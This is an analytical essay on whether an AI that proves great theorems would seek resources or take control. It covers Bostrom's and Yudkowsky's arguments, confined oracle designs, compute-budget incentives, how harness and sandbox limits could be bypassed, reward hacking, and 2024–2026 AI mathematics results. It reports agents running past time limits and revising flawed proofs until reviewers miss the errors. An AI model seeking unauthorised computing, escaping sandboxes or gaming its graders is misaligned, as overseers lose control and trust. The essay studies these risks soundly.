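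Bostrom puts less trust in laboratory results, because a strategic AI could behave well under test and differently later. But he doesn't offer the forecast either. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he writes that he is not arguing that a big breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict precisely when one will happen. His general conclusion, on page 126, is that people should view any machine with a decisive strategic advantage with grave concern. He doesn't specify in the Riemann passage how capable an AI must be to settle the hypothesis. The forecast depends on this, because an AI might find the proof long before it could overpower anyone.

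By 2021 Yudkowsky did expect a catastrophe from advanced AI. On 5 September of that year, he and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, held a long written conversation about how hard it is to make AI safe, with Nate Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky said that after AI became scalable to dangerously superhuman levels, there would at best be three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. Someone would have to use that time to stop everybody else from destroying the world. In this forecast, general superhuman ability sets off the disaster, and the proof of a theorem plays no part.

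Yudkowsky even made a remark in that conversation that counts against the theorem forecast. He thought people could get some outputs from an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, probably without destroying the world, if its makers were right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level. In a note added later, he asked readers not to present any single reply as his main argument, so these remarks show what he told Ngo but not necessarily his complete position.

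### Whether hard mathematics takes an agent

If the agency claim were true, nobody could build a great theorem-prover that was only a theorem-prover. Bostrom comes close to making this claim on pages 152 to 155, where he considers software that people intend as a tool. A programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the machine to search for one. If the search is sophisticated enough, the machine may begin by planning its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Bostrom suggests that such a plan might start with acquiring more computing and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. This differs from both of Yudkowsky's routes because the problem comes from how the machine organises its search. Nobody has given it a bad final goal, and it need not have overlooked anything.

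Bostrom gives a small real example of a search that used something its designers hadn't meant to provide. Researchers had an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, build an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. At first they concluded that the successful circuit shouldn't work. The algorithm had no information about computers, but the circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial and amplified signals from personal computers nearby.

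Bostrom says that a machine at that point is still very far from killing the people who might interrupt it. It would probably need a model of the world at least as detailed as a normal adult's even to conceive of a workable plan for taking over. A program that works only with axioms and lemmas has no representation of people or other computers. Bostrom's text therefore supports a weaker claim, that very powerful and general search may turn into something like agency without anyone intending it.

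In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He didn't know how to build such an AI safely, but he imagined that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that worked. He said that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, pursuing it would immediately become the obvious line of research. So Yudkowsky did not hold the agency claim as a law without exceptions.

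Yudkowsky argued that hard reasoning in one field has much in common with hard reasoning in others. Ngo had proposed training an AI only on theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems and another solving them. His intuition was that this AI could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was underestimating what proving theorems requires. Humans do mathematics by reusing abilities that evolved for making stone tools and dealing with other humans, so he expected skill at proofs to carry over to tools and manipulation. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would inevitably learn most of what it needs to drive blue ones.

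Human mathematicians are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so they had to use abilities that had developed for other purposes. This shows that one kind of mind can do mathematics with general-purpose reasoning, but not that an AI trained on proofs from the start would have to do the same.

The car analogy also concerns ability, while the catastrophe requires an AI that uses its ability against people. Yudkowsky acknowledged this difference when he said designers could try to make a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Ngo suggested that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. An AI with a different history might be just as clever and not want to take over. Yudkowsky denied that evolution was the only reason, and added that removing five causes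 of a disaster doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. In 2021, neither had evidence that could settle the point.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that a dangerous mind might not be needed to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about the prime factors of whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c. He could imagine a "shallow mind" proving it by memorising a huge number of fairly simple patterns through self-play and searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he didn't rule it out. He made this allowance for a theorem "only mildly far out of human reach". Whether the Riemann hypothesis fits that description is a matter of opinion, because nobody could have said in advance how far out of reach its proof was.

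Ngo replied that he meant something stronger, an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than humans and perhaps understood nothing else. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he supports this by noting that AIs had solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less general ability than people had expected them to need. These surprises make it reasonable to doubt confident claims about what mathematics requires, but they can't show that the pattern will continue for the hardest problems, where narrow methods might fail.

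The distinction between shallow and deep patterns makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test. If a system proves a great theorem and harms nobody, a defender can always say that its patterns must have been shallow, so a harmless result could never count against the agency claim. Testing the claim requires a measure of depth that doesn't depend on whether the system turned out to be dangerous. The car analogy suggests measuring ability in fields where nobody trained the system, because deep mathematical ability should carry over to them. An AI that outclassed every mathematician but was hopeless at designing tools or persuading people would be strong evidence against his view. If mathematical skill and general planning skill improved together, that would support his view of abilities, but not yet his fears about motives.

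Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "goal". A commenter on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* discusses Yudkowsky's question of whether a system that solves science problems contains "a little goal-oriented mind" that works backwards from what it wants to predict. A theorem-prover does something similar when it chooses a lemma because the theorem would follow from it. In that sense any good prover has goals, but they are statements to prove. The Riemann catastrophe also requires the prover to have goals about the machines it runs on and the people who control them. A defender of the agency claim has to explain why getting better at choosing lemmas would give the prover such goals.

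### Doing mathematics within bounds

Several writers have designed systems on the assumption that an AI can do hard mathematics without any such goals, or at least without a chance to act on them. Bostrom describes one himself on page 146 of *Superintelligence*. It is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and it is limited to a fixed number of computing steps. Its goal is to answer a single question already loaded into its memory, and it shuts down after delivering the answer. The operators reset it before asking another question.

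He thinks mathematics is especially suitable for this. Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as many mathematical problems are. People could ask it to prove or disprove a proposition and then verify the proof by a simple mechanical procedure. This passage comes 24 pages after his version of the catastrophe, which is the best known, and explains how someone might safely ask a superintelligence the same sort of question.

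A stricter design is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. It comes from a dialogue in which Alice proposes ways to confine a question-answering AI and Bob finds flaws in each. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, and he objects that it could manipulate the people who receive its answers. She limits each answer to a few bits, and he points out that the timing of the answer could also carry information. In the final design, people choose the theorem in advance and the AI sends its proof, which nobody ever reads, to a checking program. The program outputs a single 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it.

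If the checker is sound, the AI can't fake a 1. It can only withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 might mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one or that it chose not to reveal one. A proof that people can read gives the AI far more scope. A file of 17 million lines, the length of Alpöge's proof, can hold more than a billion bits even at ten characters a line.

Bob accepts that the complete system might work, but complains that it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the axioms prove the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. Researchers who want to make AI safe seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is finding the right statement. If the AI could suggest theorems as well as prove them, it would regain a way to influence people. Although he questions the system's value, even Bob, the pessimist in the dialogue,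 thinks that a sufficiently confined AI might settle the Riemann hypothesis without a catastrophe.

Drexler goes further, arguing that most useful systems need no such confinement. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, Drexler reasons, people can apply superintelligent ability to small tasks with a definite end. He notes that Bostrom states instrumental convergence for agents that are situated in a world and for goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and Drexler lists theorem-provers among the systems that are neither agents nor situated in any conventional sense. He argues that acquiring resources or securing its own survival would be wasted effort for a system with a task of limited scope and duration, and that training can stop it from even planning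 to do so.

Drexler had put the idea more simply in a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describing AI systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

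Drexler's argument depends on people setting bounded tasks, and he recognises that they may not. He imagines a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid. He also expects AI as a whole to keep acquiring resources by providing services that people pay for, without any single agent having this as its goal.

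A time limit alone doesn't remove the incentive to take more computing, even when the task is bounded. Suppose a prover has T hours to find a proof and can spend t of them acquiring machines that make it k times faster. If it does no mathematics in the meantime, it then gets through k(T − t) hours' worth of work instead of T. The detour pays whenever

t < T(1 − 1/k)

If extra computers would make a program ten times faster, it gets more computation done by acquiring them as long as this takes less than nine tenths of the time available. A program that has one second to translate a sentence would need to find the extra machines in under 0.9 seconds, so Drexler is right that it would gain nothing in practice. A prover with 30 days could spend almost 27 of them getting more computers and still do more computation than it would have without them. Proving a great theorem is likely to be a long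 task like this.

A limit on the total number of computing steps, as in Bostrom's oracle, works better. If every step counts against the limit wherever it runs, new machines let the prover finish sooner but not search further, and acquiring them uses up steps. This holds only if the limit is part of the AI's goal. If the goal is to get the answer by any means and the operators cut the AI off after a certain number of steps, it has a reason to continue the search on a machine they don't control. Bostrom proposes building the restriction into the oracle's goal, but he warns that a concept such as "designated resources" might not survive a change in how the AI understands the world, much as "phlogiston" did not survive in chemistry.

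## How do language models solve hard mathematics, and what limits their computing?

Bostrom would include a limit on computing in his oracle's goal. The limits on today's theorem-proving language models mostly come instead from the programs that run them and the people who pay for the machines. How well these limits hold depends on what the model can do during a run.

### From predicting text to solving problems

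A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function

p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V)

Here V is the vocabulary of tokens, V^Fin is the set of finite sequences of tokens, and Δ(V) is the set of probability distributions over V. θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To write an answer, a program picks a token using the probabilities the function gives, adds it to the text and evaluates the function again.

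In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Some then continue pretraining on mathematical papers, web pages and code, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues describe in *From Solvers to Research* (2026). By then the model has processed a great many proofs, but it has learned to write whatever is likely to come next, which in mathematics can be a common mistake.

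Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare a numerical answer with the known one. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains the procedure in detail for a model called R1-Zero. It rewarded a correct final answer and a response in the required format, and ignored the quality of the working. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt with reward r then received the score

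A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for the others. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

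R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its working became steadily longer, although no reward depended on length, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Longer working helps because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the model can build on intermediate results much as a person uses scratch paper. A language model trained to write out long working before it answers is called a reasoning model. In July 2025, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company's o1 model had thought for seconds, while its latest experimental model thought for hours, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

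A program can't check a proof by looking up a single number in an answer key. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) present in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, therefore learns in Lean, where a program checks proofs automatically. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the reward in theorem proving is typically binary, so a completed proof either succeeds or fails. A proof with one small gap then gets the same reward as nonsense, which makes hard theorems difficult to learn from.

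A tight limit on length makes them harder still. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares the limit with the difficulty of the problem in a ratio

ξ = H ÷ E[T]

where H is the number of tokens the model may write and E[T] is the average number it needs to reach its first correct solution. The theory treats a ratio of about 1 as a turning point. A model that needs 60,000 tokens on average and may write only 30,000 has a ratio of 0.5, so many of its attempts end before they can earn anything.

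### Many attempts and a way to choose

A model can use extra computing to reason for longer or to make several attempts in parallel, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) explains. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes an advanced version of Google's Deep Think that explores several branches of a proof at once and can combine them before it answers.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

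1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a problem that the model solves only 2% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 400 | 99.97% |

The last 200 attempts raise the chance by less than two percentage points. Bostrom's agent would make them anyway, but a language model's operator decides how many to buy. At $10 an attempt, running 400 at once instead of 200 costs $2,000 more. The operator can also run the attempts one after another and stop at the first proof that passes a check. With a cap of 200, this takes about 49 attempts on average.

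Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, because they all come from the same model and share its weaknesses. Suppose the 2% is an average over two equally common kinds of problem, one where each attempt succeeds 4% of the time and one where the model always fails. Then 200 attempts solve about half of the problems instead of 98%, and 10,000 attempts would solve no more.

Someone also has to pick the right attempt. For questions with a short answer, the simplest method is to take the most common answer. DeepSeek-AI raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% this way. Voting works when the model is usually right, but it would probably fail at a success rate of 2%, because 200 attempts would contain about four correct answers and one wrong answer may appear far more often.

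A language model can also grade the attempts. Suppose four of 200 attempts are correct, and the grader accepts every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. It would accept the four correct proofs and about two of the 196 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system whose verifier judges each candidate solution three times to improve reliability. Repetition reduces random mistakes, but the same grader is likely to miss the same subtle error every time.

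A grader can even make errors harder to find. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which an agent revises an argument until reviewer agents approve it. When the agent can't fix a flaw, it occasionally ends up with an argument that is still wrong but whose error the reviewers no longer detect.

### What Lean checks

Lean avoids this problem by checking proofs with a program that contains no language model. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Much of the proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as "rewrite this expression" or "use induction". Lean turns them into a complete series of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions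 in Lean's logic. A faulty tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks what the tactic produced.

The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. A simpler problem is that Lean has a placeholder for unfinished proofs, and a file that uses it can look complete while relying on an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. In a discussion of automatically generated proofs, Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, asks whether a project checks that its proofs use only the three standard axioms.

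Lean's *Language Reference* recommends a tool named comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The user writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Because a Lean file can contain code that runs during the build, comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, which should isolate that code from the rest of the computer. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof in the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the user's statement. One edition of Lean's manual lists "unaligned AI" and proof competitions with large rewards among the cases that call for this precaution. Anthropic reports that the Lean version of an earlier result by Claude about the zeta function passes this check.

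Comparator can't check whether the user's formal statement means what the user intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, a type with no negative values. A user who asks whether a − b is always at least 0 may therefore get a valid proof that it is, although in ordinary arithmetic 3 − 5 is −2. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the kernel's check from what they call semantic review, in which people assess whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics. Liu notes that mathematicians disputed this point about a Lean proof on fluid flow that OpenAI released in September 2026.

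For the Riemann hypothesis, this review requires a person to understand the final statement and the definitions it depends on, such as those of the zeta function and its zeros. The reviewer doesn't need to read the 17 million lines of proof, because the kernel checks them. Neither the review nor the kernel's check covers how the machine obtained the computers it used to find the proof.

### Agents that split the work

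Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as one to search the literature or run a calculation. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model therefore acts on the outside world only through the harness, until the harness lets it run programs that can act on their own.

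Harnesses help most with long problems. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the model proves each one 20% of the time. An attempt to prove all five at once succeeds with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so it takes 3,125 attempts on average. If a checker confirms each lemma separately, the model can keep the lemmas it has proved and retry only the others. Each lemma then takes five attempts on average, for a total of 25.

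In Zheng and colleagues' AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent agrees on the question with a mathematician and then assigns parts of it to other agents, which search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The agents share files and keep a permanent record of failed approaches. Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, repeatedly drafts, verifies and corrects an argument and searches the web to check theorems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

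Rethlas, a system that Liu describes, uses one agent to write a proof and another to referee it. The writing agent keeps its notes from round to round to remember dead ends. The referee starts fresh each time and reads only the proof and its references, because a model that has followed the reasoning behind a proof tends to accept it. Rethlas also turns off literature search in every other round, so that the agent has to work without existing papers.

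### Where the stop comes from

A compute budget is the limit on tokens, time, money or machines that people set for a run. A language model is a function that computes only when a program calls it. The simplest budget is a cap on tokens, after which the program stops calling the model, even mid-sentence. Epoch AI, an organisation that tests models on difficult mathematics, normally sets a hard token cap. When it tested Zheng and colleagues' AI co-mathematician, it used the developers' own software, which had no such cap but required a final answer after 48 hours. The developers' internal tests had a 24-hour limit. Most attempts finished well within it, but on hard problems the system occasionally continued past it when no person stepped in.

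The harness can also end a run for other reasons. Rethlas stops when its referee finds no serious errors and no gaps. The co-mathematician's agents can report failure to the coordinator if they can't satisfy the reviewers, a rule Zheng and colleagues introduced to avoid infinite loops. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a separate control program. After each failure, this program estimates the cost of another attempt and its chance of success, then either continues or divides the problem into different lemmas. On part of a collection of university competition problems, the agent reduced costs by 28.9% compared with a fixed number of steps and solved no fewer problems.

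Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about when an agent has finished. In these systems, the operator chooses a test, and the run ends when a proof passes it. This happens even if the model would still put the chance of error at one in a million, because the harness does not use the model's estimate. An operator can also loosen the rule. Liu mentions a command in coding agents that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. If it never reaches the goal, only a limit on time or money will stop it.

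All these stops work only while the harness controls the machines. An agent that could edit the harness, or start a copy of itself somewhere else, could bypass them.

### Three kinds of run

Resource-seeking means taking, or trying to take, more computing, money, time or access than people granted. How much a model's good behaviour reveals about resource-seeking depends on what the model could do during the run.

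| Kind of run | What the model can do | How it might gain computing | What it means if the model takes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Write text | It has no action that would do so | Nothing about its willingness to take more |
| Sandboxed | Use tools and run code on isolated machines | Alter limits inside the sandbox, or escape through a flaw | It may have held back, or been unable to break out |
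| Connected | Use a network and credentials, such as passwords or account keys | Rent machines, log in to others, or start further agents | Evidence of restraint, if more computing was within reach and would have helped |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model took the July 2025 olympiad test in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet, tools or code. Under those conditions, it could not have seized a data centre. At most, it could have tried to influence the people who read its answers, which is the danger Bob kept raising in the dialogue about the oracle on the Moon.

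In a sandboxed run, the harness limits how much processing power, memory and disk space each program may use, and for how long. An agent may still get a lot of hardware legitimately. The co-mathematician's agents have a tool that spreads a large calculation over separate cloud machines, so asking for more computers is an ordinary part of their work. It becomes resource-seeking only if an agent exceeds what the operator has allowed, for example by changing a time limit or breaking out of the sandbox to reach other machines.

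Many people give agents much more freedom than this. Liu explains that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code run commands and read and write files on the user's computer. If that computer holds the keys to a cloud account, an agent with network access may be able to use them to rent more machines. The run is then connected, even if the user only wanted help with a lemma. A sandboxed run is also in effect connected if the sandbox has an unnoticed route to the internet.

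### Does rewarding correct answers create a goal?

R1-Zero's reward covered only correctness and format, so its training is about as close as real training comes to Bostrom's agent that cares only about an answer. But the training program uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This doesn't require the finished model to have the reward, or the truth about mathematics, as a final goal.

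The same training could produce several different models. One might have learned habits that produce correct mathematics and have no goals beyond the current problem. Another might aim for the checker's approval, and a third might have some other goal in the world and give correct answers because that serves it. All three would give the same answers in a sealed run on ordinary problems, so high accuracy can't show which one a developer has made.

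There is good evidence that what a model learns follows the scorer more closely than the developer's intention. In reward hacking, a model scores well by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. DeepSeek-AI observed that neural-network scorers are vulnerable to this in long training, so it used fixed rules to score mathematics. When it trained the later model R1, it needed such networks to judge general helpfulness and safety. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps might lead to reward hacking. This supports the Riemann scenario's warning that people get what they specified, but it does not show that the model has a goal beyond the attempt it is working on.

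Training can also affect how much computing a model uses. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on mathematics with a cap on the length of each attempt. An attempt that reached the cap without an answer received no reward. One model trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 percentage points higher on AIME than the untrained version when both had that limit, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000 tokens. With the higher limit, it used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the untrained version. Forcing it to continue didn't restore the lost accuracy, and the same tendency to stop early appeared on science and coding questions.

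These models left most of the available computing unused even where it would have helped, unlike the system in the thought experiment, which seeks ever more. By contrast, when DeepSeek-AI doubled R1-Zero's cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, the model's working suddenly became longer and its scores rose. Both results suggest that a model learns to use whatever length earns rewards under the cap. Neither is much evidence about how models would use other resources. A model that usually writes short answers may still take over a second machine if a task seems to require one. The models in the budget study are also far weaker than those that prove new theorems.

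In this kind of training, the model can only write text, so it has no chance to take a computer, and training neither rewards nor punishes such theft. But an agent that learns while using tools may earn the full reward for an attempt that succeeds by breaking a limit, unless the scorer also checks how the agent did it. Developers don't necessarily keep the two kinds of training separate. The Decoder reported that, according to the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, the reinforcement learning system behind the olympiad model had also helped train the company's general agent. A model that learned to prove theorems may therefore share much of its training with one that operates computers.

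Developers also reward qualities other than correctness. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward based on 66,000 comparisons of helpfulness and another based on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Because R1 was not trained for correct answers alone, it resembles Bostrom's agent less than R1-Zero does. But these rewards are based on the model's written replies to prompts, and a model that gives a safe reply about stealing computers might still steal them if it had the means.

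The experiments don't settle the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky because they didn't measure the models' goals about the outside world or their skill at planning and manipulation. Testing for such goals requires runs in which a capable model could take more computing power, would benefit from doing so, and has clear instructions not to.

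## What had models solved by October 2026, and on what budgets?

Between July 2024 and October 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems for school students to answering questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. AI companies produced most of the famous results themselves, using unreleased models, and seldom disclosed the cost. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" (recounted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

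Some of the published figures are limits that people set before a run, such as $300 per problem. Others record what a run had used by the time it succeeded, such as the 88 hours that OpenAI gave for its best-known proof. Figures of the second kind don't show whether the run had a limit or what it was.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth 42 points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 a fourth, for a total of 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps in Lean. While working on a contest problem, it also trained on variations of that problem. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and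 the system took up to three days on some of them.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. OpenAI's model scored 35 points in the two timed sessions without using tools. According to The Decoder, three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs independently. Google DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, also scored 35 within the time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded it.

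The contest rules limited how long these models could work but not how much computing they could use, so a company could run thousands of copies in parallel for four and a half hours. The Decoder mentions hints that OpenAI's entry consisted of several agents. The critic Gary Marcus asked what each problem had cost, and OpenAI did not say.

In an interview with Scientific American, Alexander Wei of OpenAI described the progress in terms of the time students get per problem, which is about ten minutes on AIME, the American competition on which DeepSeek-AI tested R1-Zero, and ninety at the Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that sceptical mathematicians began to experiment with the models after the 2025 results, but it adds that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Solving them didn't show that a model could settle an open question.

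### The first open problems

First Proof, one of several attempts to close that gap, collected problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but not yet published. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI described running an internal model on all ten problems of the first round. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees reviewed the answers without knowing who had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

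Epoch AI's testing programme, FrontierMath, includes several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers of difficulty, the hardest at research level. It also has a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the budget for these as one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem, with web search and programming tools. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first one an AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it and failed.

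On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more famous result. One of its models had disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which says that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than n. The model showed that some arrangements have more such pairs than the conjecture allows. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes admiring mathematicians, including Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself. OpenAI presented the result as the work of an autonomous AI system, but the pages that report it give no figure for the computing.

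The proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that formalizing it in Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A paper can cite such a theorem in a line, but a Lean proof has to derive it from the beginning. The length of Alpöge's proof, 17 million lines, is therefore a poor guide to how much new mathematics it contains.

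On 19 July Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of an older model, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

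That is $200 per result, excluding the cost of any problems the model failed to solve and of preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help. Experts also found at least one of the ten results less original than it first appeared. Scientific American reported that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that OpenAI seemed to overlook this earlier work in its initial announcement.

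### Sixty-eight Erdős problems at $300 each

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, designed a test to count failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his site that were still open in August 2026. He wanted each to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model made one attempt at each conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, had spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. The model could look up how much time and money it had left. It could run any command inside a sealed container with no network connection, and it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers. Comparator, the strict tool described earlier, checked the result in a second container.

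A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none. At $300 an attempt, testing Astra on all 68 cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

Astra had more money than the rules allowed. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra kept to the limit that the software displayed, but attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores and disqualified a third solution, which had cost $405.

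The disqualified solution concerned a question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The first n powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Other sets can have a slightly smaller largest member. For example, the first four powers of two are 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have the property. Erdős believed that the largest member of a set of n numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction if the set is large enough.

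Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Spending eleven times as much as in the original test produced three more solutions. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the remaining conjectures, solved none.

The cost also varied widely between attempts at the same conjecture. Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271. With a limit of $100, only two of the six would have succeeded. It settled another in one of three attempts, for $363, which was above the original limit of $300. A score on this test therefore depends on the budget as well as the model, and a zero means only that the model found nothing within that limit.

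By 29 October the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, and many came from OpenAI's release earlier that month, so Astra's score is still two. Epoch sometimes calls the 68 conjectures problems, but they cover 65 numbered problems on Bloom's site, because one problem is counted as three conjectures and another as two.

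### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for solving a problem about them, as it had for the Riemann hypothesis. The problem is whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly will always do so under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, two that the motion always stays smooth and two that it can break down, and proving any one of them would solve it.

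On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of breakdown in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the paper's solution, a smooth outside force stirs a fluid at rest until a shrinking vortex reaches unlimited speed, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The manuscript is 166 pages long, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI says it used an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra for the run. It organised copies of the model into groups of agents that exchanged messages, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and the company reports that it monitored and isolated them. By its account, they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

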